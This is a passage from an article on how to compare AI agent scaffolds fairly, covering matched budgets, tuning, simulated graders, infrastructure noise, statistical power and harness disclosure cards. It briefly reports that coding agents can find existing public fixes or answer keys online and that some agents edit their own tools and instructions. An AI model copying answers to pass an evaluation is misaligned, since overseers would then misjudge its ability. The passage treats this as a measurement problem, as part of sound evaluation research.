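He also derives how many samples cost as much as a debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, each prompt has c tokens and each answer has ℓ. After the opening round, every agent also reads the other K − 1 answers from the previous round. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample, c + ℓ, gives

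```
k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × ℓ / (c + ℓ)
```

With five agents, two rounds, and prompts and answers of equal length, k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A vote over five samples would use a quarter of the debate's budget.

#### Tests at equal budgets

In one experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, debate scored 1.5 points below voting with the same number of tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat voting on the same benchmark. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, the best scores were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, in which models build on one another's drafts. The mixture used five different models, so part of its lead may come from their variety. A vote among the same five models would be a better baseline.

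*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents and teams under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Each question required several linked facts, and no agent had tools. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next.

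| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the best average in every row except the first, where the limit allowed almost no reasoning. By 10,000 tokens, debate had nearly caught up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark, debate scored three to five points higher than the standard single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela count these results as ties because the confidence intervals overlap.

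They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Let C be everything the single agent can read, M the messages that a team derives from it and Y the correct answer. Since M is made from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

The argument assumes that the model makes full use of C. To see what happens when it can't, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text that Qwen3-30B received. The single agent did better when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential team did better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead.

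These results don't conflict with the gains from sub-calls on OOLONG, because a long input has a similar effect to corruption if the model can't find what matters in it. Delegation can also pass the repeated-sampling test. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent beat the best of 25 attempts by a trained single agent.

Token use is harder to match when agents have tools. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three on simulated customer service. They capped the team's total output tokens based on how many the single agent had used. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and subject area and tied in the other. In two of the 13 combinations, the single agent succeeded less than 45% of the time, so the rule proposed by Kim and colleagues predicted that a team would help. Instead, the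 team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

#### What to count

Scaffolds with the same budget in one unit can use very different amounts of another. In the 40-letter example, the ReAct agent that reads one letter per turn uses about 20 times as many input tokens as the recursive scaffold with one sub-call per letter. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ReAct agent's input costs only about three times as much as the recursive scaffold's. The ReAct agent writes about 4,100 tokens, so a limit on output tokens would not restrict most of its token use.

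Yang and Shi nevertheless counted only output tokens. Their single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and if they had counted input tokens too, most of the total for the team of agents would have been repeated copies of its prompts. Leaving these out is reasonable for comparing how much reasoning each system does, but a company choosing between the two would still have to pay for them.

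The costs that Zhang and colleagues report for their minimal and full scaffolds show how the answer can depend on the unit:

| Model | Tokens, minimal | Tokens, full | Cost, minimal | Cost, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9 million | 10.0 million | $34.19 | $23.05 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.4 million | 47.7 million | $24.29 | $33.83 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.7 million | 24.5 million | $12.54 | $21.39 |

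The full scaffold scored higher with all three models and used fewer tokens, so a larger token budget can't explain its gains. It still cost more with Kimi and GLM, perhaps because it rewrites the history and so benefits less from prompt caching.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples and the number of tool calls. No study can equalise all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results.

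#### Limits that one scaffold doesn't reach

Two scaffolds given the same limit may not use the same amount of it. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about half as much visible reasoning when run as a single agent as it did in the sequential team. VentureBeat reports that a plain ReAct agent stopped improving beyond a certain budget, while one with a budget-tracking plug-in kept improving. A high limit therefore does little for a plain loop that stops before reaching it. Running the loop several times and choosing among the answers would use the rest of the budget.

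A tight limit can hurt the more complex scaffold instead. In tests of agents that operate a microscope, *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) found that two-agent systems more often exceeded limits on time, model calls or tool calls. Single agents more often failed because they finished the task without calling the exact tool the benchmark expected, so the grading rules weren't neutral either. In the CodeAct comparison, the ten-turn limit disadvantaged the formats that allowed one tool call per turn.

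The best way to control for differences in spending is to test each scaffold at several budgets and plot its accuracy against its actual spending. The plot also shows whether one scaffold is better only at low budgets.

### Uneven tuning

Researchers usually spend more time on their own method than on the baseline, and small changes to a baseline can matter. Tran and Kiela added an instruction to consider ambiguities and alternative readings before answering. On the harder benchmark, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-agent score from 33.8% to 36.9% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 27.1% to 24.8%. One prompt therefore won't be the best baseline for every model.

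A study can also set up the new method poorly. In the customer service study, the team's planner wasn't given the descriptions of the tools that another agent would use, and that agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change data exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the main experiment with it, so their result is good evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

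To keep the comparison fair, a study can allow each scaffold the same number of revisions on practice tasks and then freeze the scaffolds before the test. It can also check its baseline against a published score. Yang and Shi checked theirs with Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 80.7% in their set-up and 82.5% on the public leaderboard.

### Other models in the experiment

A scaffold may send its sub-calls to a different model from the main one. A stronger model can improve results independently of delegation, and if the model is cheaper, the cost comparison partly reflects its price. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, avoids this by directing the main agent, its sub-agents and every other model name in the scaffold to the same model. Researchers who want to study the cheaper arrangement can add it as a separate condition.

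Benchmarks may also use a model to play the customer or grade the answers. Yang and Shi cite an experiment in which one agent's success on shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the simulated customer changed. In their own study, the combination that ended in a tie became a ten-point win for the team when they used the benchmark's default customer. A study should use the same simulated customer and grader for every scaffold and, if it can, repeat the main comparison with a different customer or grader.

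### Infrastructure failures

Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that computing resources alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by six percentage points between the least and most generous set-ups. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), extra capacity up to three times the specified resources mostly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed.

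Resource limits can bias a comparison of scaffolds even when both have the same machine. A scaffold that runs several sub-agents or programs at once needs more memory at its peak, so it may crash where a simple loop would not. The Terminal-Bench team now runs tasks with ample resources and then chooses limits that don't affect the scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and frontier models rarely run out of time.

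Some runs will still fail, and a study should decide how to handle them before seeing the results. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but keeps those in which the agent itself used up the memory, which is sensible because the memory failure is part of how the agent behaves. *MemDev-Bench* reruns interrupted runs in every condition. Excluding failed runs is riskier when most of them come from one scaffold, as in the GAIA study, where counting them as failures halved the scaffold gap for Opus 4.7. A study should then report scores both with and without those runs.

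Faulty tasks seem to distort comparisons less. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents.

### Public test answers

Many coding benchmarks use problems that programmers have already fixed in public. A scaffold with web access, or with the project's later history on disk, may let the model find the fix instead of working it out. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, removed that history and blocked network access except to download software packages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Opus 4.8's by 9.1 points. The newer model seems to have benefited much more from access to existing fixes.

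If only one of two scaffolds has a browser, part of its lead may come from answers it found online. Both should therefore have the same network access, and private tasks are even better. Researchers can't block the network when the task is to search the web, so they have to read the trajectories for signs that the agent found the answer key.

Rewording questions is a weaker check for memorisation. When Tran and Kiela had a model rephrase their benchmark questions, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. They take this as a sign that the original questions had been memorised, but memorisation should make accuracy fall when the wording changes. The new wording may just have been clearer.

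### Random variation

The same agent can get a different score each time it runs. Across the 12 set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though each run covered all 500 tasks. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task.

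Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold, so the experiment no longer measured the model's normal performance. Repeated runs at the normal temperature are a better remedy.

The gap between scaffolds can still be far larger than the run-to-run variation. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a more elaborate one.

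#### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose one scaffold really succeeds five points more often than another, with both near 60%. A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting this difference, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. When each scaffold gets its own sample of tasks, the number needed per scaffold is

```
7.85 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500
```

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate. If both scaffolds attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their outcomes differ affect the comparison. With disagreement on 20% of tasks, the number is

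```
7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 630
```

Pairing the tasks cuts the number of runs needed by more than half, but most benchmarks still have too few tasks. The table shows roughly the smallest difference that a single run per task can detect under the same assumptions.

| Number of tasks | Separate tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 points | 18 points |
| 66 | 24 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 13 points |
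| 150 | 16 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points |

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks in the benchmark's current version. Kim and colleagues used subsets of 20 to 100 tasks.

A large relative difference between scaffolds can come from only a few tasks. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference between two coding scaffolds, 2% against 12%, on 50 tasks. In a single run, that is one solved task against six. Even if the better scaffold also solved the other's one task, it would be ahead on five tasks and behind on none, which gives p = 0.06.

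Repeating the runs helps up to a point. Suppose rerunning either scaffold changes 13% of outcomes, as Liu and Han found on hard software tasks. Two scaffolds with identical chances on every task would then disagree on 13% of tasks by luck. If they actually disagree on 20%, the other 7% reflects real differences between them on particular tasks, and repetition can't average that away. With r runs per task, the number of tasks needed to detect five points is

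```
7.85 × (0.07 + 0.13 / r) / 0.05²
```

This gives about 630 tasks with one run per task, 360 with three and 300 with five, and never fewer than 220 however many runs are added. Running 300 tasks five times in each of two scaffolds takes 3,000 runs, compared with 1,260 for running 630 tasks once. Adding new tasks is therefore a better use of money than repeating runs, as long as new tasks are available.

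Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified. They treat its 500 tasks as fixed, so the figure applies only to comparing agents on those tasks, and claims about software work in general require a larger sample.

### A clean design

To test whether sub-calls help, a study could compare two scaffolds with the same interpreter, prompts and stored input, but include the function for calling a model in only one. The effect may depend on the model, so the study should include several models from different developers. Each scaffold would attempt the same tasks several times. The version without sub-calls could also choose each answer by a vote among repeated attempts, up to the amount the other version spent.

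Testing the two scaffolds with four models on 300 tasks, five times each, takes 12,000 runs, not counting the extra attempts. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per run, that costs around $22,000, which is expensive for a university group but a small expense for an AI company.

Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models with each of two scaffolds. This is enough to estimate the interaction between model and scaffold, which is the effect of changing scaffolds on one model minus the effect on the other. But the estimate contains the noise from both effects. If the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a scaffold effect of the same size on one model.

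Publishing the trajectories lets other people find problems that don't show up in the score, such as a tool that never worked or an answer copied from the web. Yang and Shi released theirs with the token count of every call, so anyone who disagrees with their choice of unit can redo the comparison with a different one.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

Anyone who compares models on a benchmark has to choose a scaffold. With the same scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, which rose to 55.4% in Claude Code. Using one scaffold for every model keeps a gain like this from being credited to the model, but that scaffold may suit some models more than others, partly because of how their developers trained them.

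The alternative is to run each model in the scaffold that suits it best. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and agent because the agent can greatly affect the score. This approach is more useful to someone choosing a product, but it doesn't show which part of the product accounts for the score.

Mixing the two approaches makes the scores harder to interpret. In *Accelerate Bench*, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 run in their own companies' scaffolds, while the other nine models run in Claude Code. Some of the nine may be at a disadvantage there.

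Neither approach is enough for comparing agent loops, because the scaffold itself has to vary. A fair test runs every scaffold with every model and tunes each pairing the same amount. A single fixed prompt would again favour whichever pairing it suited.

### Disclosure cards

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark score come with a "harness card", a short, seven-part description of the scaffold. The table lists each part and its entry for the full scaffold in their experiment.

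| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Execution | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Only those relevant to the task, with structured error messages |
| Context | At most 32,000 tokens, with summaries of old steps |
| Scheduling | Three attempts after a failure, return to an earlier state |
| Observability | Full logs |
| Verification | Self-checks, validation of the output, detection of loops |
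| Governance | A list of permitted actions |

A reader with two such cards can see whether the scaffolds had the same tools and step limits. The required fields don't include the maximum length of a reply or the tokens and money spent. Zhang and colleagues report these separately for their own experiment, and a card meant for comparing scaffolds should include them.

Gertler and colleagues propose a similar record that also covers changes during a run. Some agents now edit their own tools and instructions, which would make a description written at the start out of date.

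A card can't remove a confound or show which difference mattered. It also doesn't stop a developer from trying ten scaffolds and publishing only the best score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Registering the scaffolds and the analysis before the test, as Starace and Rai did in their studies, would help.
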